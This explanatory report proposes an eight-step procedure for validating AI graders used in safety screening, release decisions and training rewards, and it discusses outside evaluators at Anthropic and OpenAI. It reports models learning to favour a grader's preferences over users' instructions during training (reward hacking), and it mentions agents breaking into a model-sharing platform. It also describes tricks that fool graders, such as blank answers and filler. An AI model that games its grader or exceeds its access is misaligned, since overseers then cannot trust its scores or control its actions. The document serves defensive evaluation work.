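The eight steps below are a proposed procedure for deciding whether to rely on an AI grader. Each step adapts something that exam programmes, medical regulators or researchers on AI graders have tried, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. The minimum numbers are judgements, and an evaluator should adjust them to the possible harm. "Low stakes" means a decision that is easy to reverse, such as which of two prompts to develop further. "High stakes" covers releasing a model, screening messages that could do serious harm, and supplying the reward in training.

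| Step | Sign of failure | Minimum for low stakes | Minimum for high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and the harm an error could do | Nobody can say what result would rule the grader out | One written paragraph | Limits on false passes, false flags and severity, set before any testing |
| 2. Write the rubric and build the reference set | Experts who score separately often disagree | 100 outputs scored by one expert | 300 unsafe and 1,000 safe outputs, each scored by two experts |
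| 3. Measure agreement, severity and false passes | An error rate could plausibly exceed its limit | Counts of false passes and false flags | The same counts with confidence intervals |
| 4. Break the results down | One model family or type of output has far more errors | Read every error and note its type | At least 60 unsafe outputs in each important group |
| 5. Attack the grader | A trick turns failing outputs into passes | An afternoon of known tricks | Skilled attackers, plus a model trained against the grader |
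| 6. Fix the version and regrade an anchor set | Scores or verdicts change on the same outputs | 20 outputs at each change of version | 100 or more outputs, at each change and every week |
| 7. Send cases to experts | Experts overturn verdicts the grader was sure of | Read the most surprising verdicts | All uncertain and extreme cases, plus a random sample of the rest |
| 8. Publish the results and allow challenge | Outsiders can't check the results | Prompt, version and error counts | An outside evaluator's report, and a way to contest passes as well as fails |

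### Setting limits before testing

The written statement for a high-stakes grader should cover its context of use, including any other evidence that will count in the decision. It should also quantify the possible harm. Suppose a grader screens 100,000 requests a month to a chatbot, and 500 of them are dangerous. If the company can tolerate five of these getting through, the grader may miss at most 1%. If the grader also flags 1% of the harmless requests, the chatbot will refuse 995 legitimate ones. Whether that is acceptable isn't a statistical question, so somebody has to decide, preferably before seeing results that could sway the decision. The American nursing boards' "Go/No Go" criteria served the same purpose.

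### Building the reference set

The RAND comparison of grading methods supports starting with a short rubric written by experts and adding detail only if it makes the grader agree more closely with the experts on new outputs. Dev and colleagues recommend using AI graders to replace or supplement non-expert graders in large evaluations, but urge developers to validate any grader against experts in the field before using it.

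The experts should score each output before they see the grader's verdict, because people who review a verdict tend to miss its mistakes. They should also work separately. If they often disagree, the evaluator should rewrite the rubric before testing any grader against it. Some disagreements will remain because the cases are ambiguous. The evaluator should report those cases separately rather than force a majority verdict and count the grader wrong for choosing the other side.

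A high-stakes reference set needs both a random sample of real outputs and a separate collection of unsafe ones, and the evaluator should report the results for each. The random sample shows how the grader will perform in use, but it may contain few unsafe outputs. If 2.5% of outputs are unsafe, a random 400 will contain about ten, and a grader that catches eight of the ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The evaluator therefore has to collect unsafe outputs separately, from past incidents or from people who try to provoke them. These may be more blatant than the unsafe outputs a model produces in ordinary use, which would make the grader look better than it is.

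Part of the set should stay hidden from developers while they adjust the grader's instructions. Otherwise, the instructions may suit only the examples the developers have seen.

### Measuring agreement, severity and false passes

Overall agreement is weak evidence of a grader's accuracy when nearly all outputs are safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 comparison of safety graders, found that agreement between graders looked high mainly because they kept giving the same common label, such as "safe". Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, removes much of this inflation but doesn't show whether a grader more often passes unsafe outputs or flags safe ones.

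*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which a grader sees 100 outputs, ten of them unsafe. The grader misses five of the ten and flags none of the safe ones, so its accuracy is 95% and its kappa is about 0.64. If instead only five outputs are unsafe, and the grader catches all five but wrongly flags five safe ones, accuracy and kappa are the same, because both formulas treat a false pass and a false flag alike. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which of these graders it has, so the evaluator should always report the two kinds of error separately.

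For a grader that gives scores, the evaluator also measures severity. Adding the same constant to every score is usually enough to correct it. When Sunkavalli rescaled the scores of the Portuguese essays in addition to adding a constant, the typical error fell only from 160 points to 154, which may have been luck. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse than either, at 178, because it fitted quirks of the 100 human-scored essays used to make the correction.

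The evaluator also has to decide what to do when the grader returns "can't tell" or an unreadable reply. Leaving these cases out makes the grader look better if they are the difficult ones, and counting them as "safe" hides them. In a high-stakes test, the simplest rule is to send every such case to an expert and report how many there were.

### Correcting a count of unsafe outputs

Suppose a developer runs a grader on 2,000 outputs from a new model, and it flags 60 as unsafe. Tests on a reference set have put the grader's sensitivity, the share of unsafe outputs it flags, at 0.80. Its specificity, the share of safe outputs it passes, is 0.99. The flagged outputs are a mixture of correct and false flags. If the true share of unsafe outputs is *θ*, then:

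flagged share = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The flagged share is 60/2,000, or 0.03, so *θ* is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5%. That is roughly 51 unsafe outputs, of which the grader caught about 41 and missed about 10. The other 19 or 20 flags were false. The uncorrected figure of 3% is too high because false flags outnumber misses. The grader's accuracy is 98.5%, only one percentage point higher than the 97.5% a program would achieve by calling every output safe.

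The answer depends on the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which the evaluator knows only roughly. If the sensitivity of 0.80 comes from catching 40 of 50 known-unsafe outputs, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.67 and 0.89. If the specificity comes from five false flags on 500 safe outputs, its true value could lie between 0.977 and 0.996. The table changes one of these values at a time.

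| Sensitivity | Specificity | Unsafe outputs | Missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 51 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.67 | 0.99 | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 45 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 0.977 | 18 | 4 | 46 |
| 0.80 | 0.996 | 65 | 13 | 8 |

Because the grader's sensitivity is uncertain, the number of missed outputs could be anywhere from 5 to 20. Uncertainty about specificity affects the total even more, because with so many safe outputs, a small increase in the false-flag rate produces many more false flags. At a specificity of 0.97, all 60 flags could be false.

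*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a correction of this kind and calculates a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the new test and the reference set. Its accompanying slides add that, for a fixed number of human labels, a corrected AI grader gives a more precise estimate than those labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough.

In this example, using the grader gives a slightly less precise estimate than having experts score the new model's outputs directly. With 550 expert-scored reference outputs, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the experts had instead scored 550 randomly chosen outputs from the new model, the margin would have been about 1.3. The grader becomes worthwhile if the developer can use the same reference set to test many models, provided they fail in similar ways.

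Experts could also improve the estimate with little work by reading all 60 flagged outputs. They would find the false flags directly, so the specificity would no longer matter. If they confirmed 41, the estimated total would be 41/0.80, or about 51, and only the sensitivity would remain uncertain. The ten missed outputs are much harder to find because they are scattered among the 1,940 that the grader passed. A random sample of 200 of these would contain none of the ten about a third of the time. The experts would have to read about 500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

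### What 300 cases without a miss can prove

A developer may report that a grader caught all 300 known-unsafe outputs. If the grader's true miss rate were *m*, the chance of no misses in 300 independent cases would be (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%. If the grader is then used on 100,000 unsafe outputs, it could miss up to about 1,000 of them.

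| Known-unsafe outputs | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 outputs are ten variations on each of 30 requests, a grader that misses one variation will probably miss others of the same request. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same request, the 300 outputs are equivalent to about 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 5%. For this reason, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends confidence intervals that treat all answers to one question as a cluster. It also recommends reporting separate false-pass and false-flag rates for each line of a grader's checklist, so that the developer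 can see which lines to rewrite.

Testing a grader on old cases cannot guarantee its miss rate on new ones. If the next model produces a subtler kind of unsafe output, the 1% limit may not apply.

### Breaking the results down

A good average can hide a serious weakness in one kind of task. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had a grader choose the better of two answers in 485 comparisons, each shown in both orders. With strict instructions, the grader agreed with the benchmark in 773 of 970 verdicts (80%), enough to pass their test. But on questions about following precise instructions, it agreed in only 58 of 154 (38%).

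The most important groups for an AI grader are usually model families, including the grader's own, and types of output. The types might include refusals, code, long reasoning, replies in other languages and different categories of harm. If a set of 300 unsafe outputs is split evenly into five groups, a grader that misses none will have an upper limit of about 5% on its miss rate in each group. That limit may be too high for the most dangerous category, which should then get more cases than the others.

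Splitting the results too finely can produce false alarms. Among 20 groups, one will probably look significantly worse than the rest by chance. The evaluator should collect new outputs for any suspicious group and test it again before dismissing the result or rejecting the grader.

### Attacking the grader

An evaluator can run the easiest attacks in an afternoon. These include adding filler or confident claims to bad answers, repeating a good paragraph, swapping the order of two answers, and submitting a blank answer. Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 40 pairs of identical answers, and it correctly called every pair a tie. When both answers were blank or contained only spaces, it declared a winner in all 80 comparisons. A training system that sometimes produces blank answers could run into this fault.

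People who know how the grader works should also try to fool it, as ETS had experts do with e-rater. If the grader will supply the reward in training, the developer should train a small model against it and have experts score a sample of the model's answers at regular intervals. If the grader's scores keep rising while the experts' scores level off or fall, the model is probably exploiting the grader.

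*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI showed models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement training progresses. Passing an attack test at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that a grader would still pass at the end.

### Fixing the version and regrading an anchor set

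An anchor set is a fixed collection of expert-scored outputs that the evaluator regrades to detect changes in the grader. There are reasons to regrade it besides a new model. Usami and colleagues treat a grader as new if the developer changes the model file, the prompt's format, the rubric, the text-generation settings, the program that reads the reply, or the software that runs the model. This rule is sensible, though stricter than most developers would like. In one of their tests, 211 of 612 replies came wrapped in formatting that broke the required format, so the researchers refused to certify the grader. Sunkavalli found that asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some models' severity by more than three-quarters of the standard deviation of human scores.

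The number of anchor essays needed depends on the smallest change that matters. In Sunkavalli's audit, regrading the same 20 essays detected four of five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. Comparing average scores worked better than tracking agreement with weighted kappa, which detected a 133-point shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays.

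An evaluator can estimate how many anchors are needed with a standard formula. If *d* is the smallest shift worth detecting and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in individual scores, about 10.5 × (*s*/*d*)² anchors give a 90% chance of detecting that shift. On a ten-point scale, with *s* at 1 point and *d* at 0.3, that is about 117 anchors.

For a pass/fail grader, the evaluator counts the verdicts that changed in each direction. Suppose a new version passes nine anchors that the old one flagged and flags one that the old one passed. If the two versions were equally strict, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Most of the anchors should be borderline, because both versions are likely to give blatantly unsafe outputs the same verdict.

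Regrading is cheap enough to do every week. Sunkavalli's whole audit used more than 110,000 calls to AI models and cost about $460. A weekly check can reveal a change that the company hosting the grader never announced.

### Choosing the cases for experts

An evaluator can find uncertain cases by regrading each output several times and picking those whose verdict changes, or by picking outputs that score close to the pass mark. Extreme cases include unexpected zeros, perfect scores for weak models, and large disagreements between graders. The missed errors in Massachusetts would have been much easier to find in a list of these cases than in the averages.

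Neither list will reveal an error that the grader makes confidently and other graders share, so experts also need to read a random sample of ordinary passes, without knowing how the grader scored them. If they find as many errors per output in the random sample as in the uncertain cases, the grader's uncertainty doesn't predict its errors, and the evaluator should put more of the experts' time into random checks.

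### Publishing the results and hearing challenges

A published result should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the grading. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends stating at least the range of scores, the rule for extracting a score from the grader's reply, and how the developer calculated any average score. A grader can write "4" while assigning some probability to 3 and 5, so two developers could report different scores from the same reply. When the stakes are high, the developer should also publish the limits it set in advance, the number of false passes and false flags for every group, the attacks that worked, and the date of the last anchor check.

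Publishing everything would make the grader easier to exploit. A developer could train a model on the reference outputs, or use a list of successful attacks to get a bad model approved. The evaluator can reduce this risk by describing how it built the reference set but keeping the outputs secret, and by replacing some of them regularly.

Undeserved passes draw few complaints, so the evaluator should invite users and outside researchers to challenge the grader by submitting outputs they think it wrongly passed. Experts would score each contested output without knowing who submitted it or the grader's verdict, and they could change that verdict in either direction. If a challenge succeeds, the evaluator should look for similar outputs, since the same fault has probably affected others. The success rate of challenges does not measure the grader's error rate, for the same reason that school appeals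 in Texas could not measure the scoring engine's error rate.

### What published proposals cover

The proposal by Usami and colleagues began as a "psychometric datasheet", a specification sheet for a grader. They call a grader's preference between two identical answers "dark current", after the small current that light sensors produce in darkness. They require a grader to pass one test on identical answers and another on choosing the better of two different answers. The second test is necessary because a grader that called every pair a tie would pass the first perfectly.

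The results for one of their graders, Qwen 2.5 32B, show why a datasheet should also state how serious each kind of error is. The researchers gave it 102 pairs of different answers in both orders, once with neutral instructions and once with strict ones, which produced 204 verdicts for each set of instructions.

| Verdict | Neutral instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 168 | 120 |
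| Worse answer | 35 | 16 |
| Tie | 1 | 67 |
| Unreadable reply | 0 | 1 |

The strict instructions halved the number of wrong choices but produced many more ties. If an unreadable reply is as bad as a wrong choice, the strict version is better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. That might be true if an expert reviews every tie, but not if the developer needs a winner each time.

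Rao and Callison-Burch examined reporting in 24 papers on AI graders and found that few stated how they had handled ties, unreadable replies or cases the grader could not assess. They also show that five statistics often reported side by side, including three kinds of correlation, always give the same number on pass/fail verdicts, so listing several makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Kappa does add information, because it falls below the correlation when the grader and the humans pass different shares of the outputs.

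Their checklist also covers how the developer combined results from several criteria. In one example, a grader has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy, common criterion and 0.2 on a hard, rare one. Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. Reporting only the pooled figure would hide the grader's failure on the rare criterion.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides a grader's reliability into four parts: whether its verdicts are valid, whether biases such as position bias affect them, whether several graders' errors are independent, and whether others can audit the process. It measures validity with accuracy, kappa and a rank correlation.

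| Proposal | What it contributes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Usami and colleagues | An exact definition of the grader, tests on identical and different answers, and a cost for each kind of error | Severity on a fixed scale, new expert labels, and training a model against the grader |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Clear rules for reporting agreement, missing verdicts and combined results | How to choose experts, attack the grader or monitor new versions |
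| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | A test of whether several graders make the same mistakes | Separate rates for false passes and false flags |

Usami and colleagues acknowledge that their pass marks are working rules, not limits derived from the harm an error would cause, and that nobody has shown that the audit improves decisions. Both points apply equally to the eight-step procedure.

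### Who should check the grader

A developer knows its own grader best, but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. In the Hewlett competition, the vendors of the scoring engines agreed to take part only if nobody ran statistical tests. An AI company that validates the grader it uses to clear its own models has a similar conflict of interest.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees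 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended heavily on redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

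Validating a grader should need much less secrecy. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a model from the fact that a grader missed 10 of 51 unsafe outputs. The company could ask the evaluator to withhold the outputs but let it publish every error count.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's task comes closest to checking a grader. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions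 and limits of its work. Every evaluator should have that right, because a favourable report means little if readers don't know what the evaluator couldn't examine.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and considers the four assessors credible, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

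Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator's staff from working inside two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one team to compare the companies' graders on the same reference set.

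When a grader supplies rewards, an outside evaluator needs to see scores and sample outputs during training, because the model may learn to exploit the grader months before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents that began earlier in development, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

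For high stakes, the developer could run most of the tests while an outside evaluator keeps the locked part of the reference set and draws the random samples. The two should agree on the limits and the terms of publication before the first result, and the evaluator should publish the error counts even if the grader fails. Ideally, a regulator or another body that doesn't depend on the developer for money or access would choose the evaluator.
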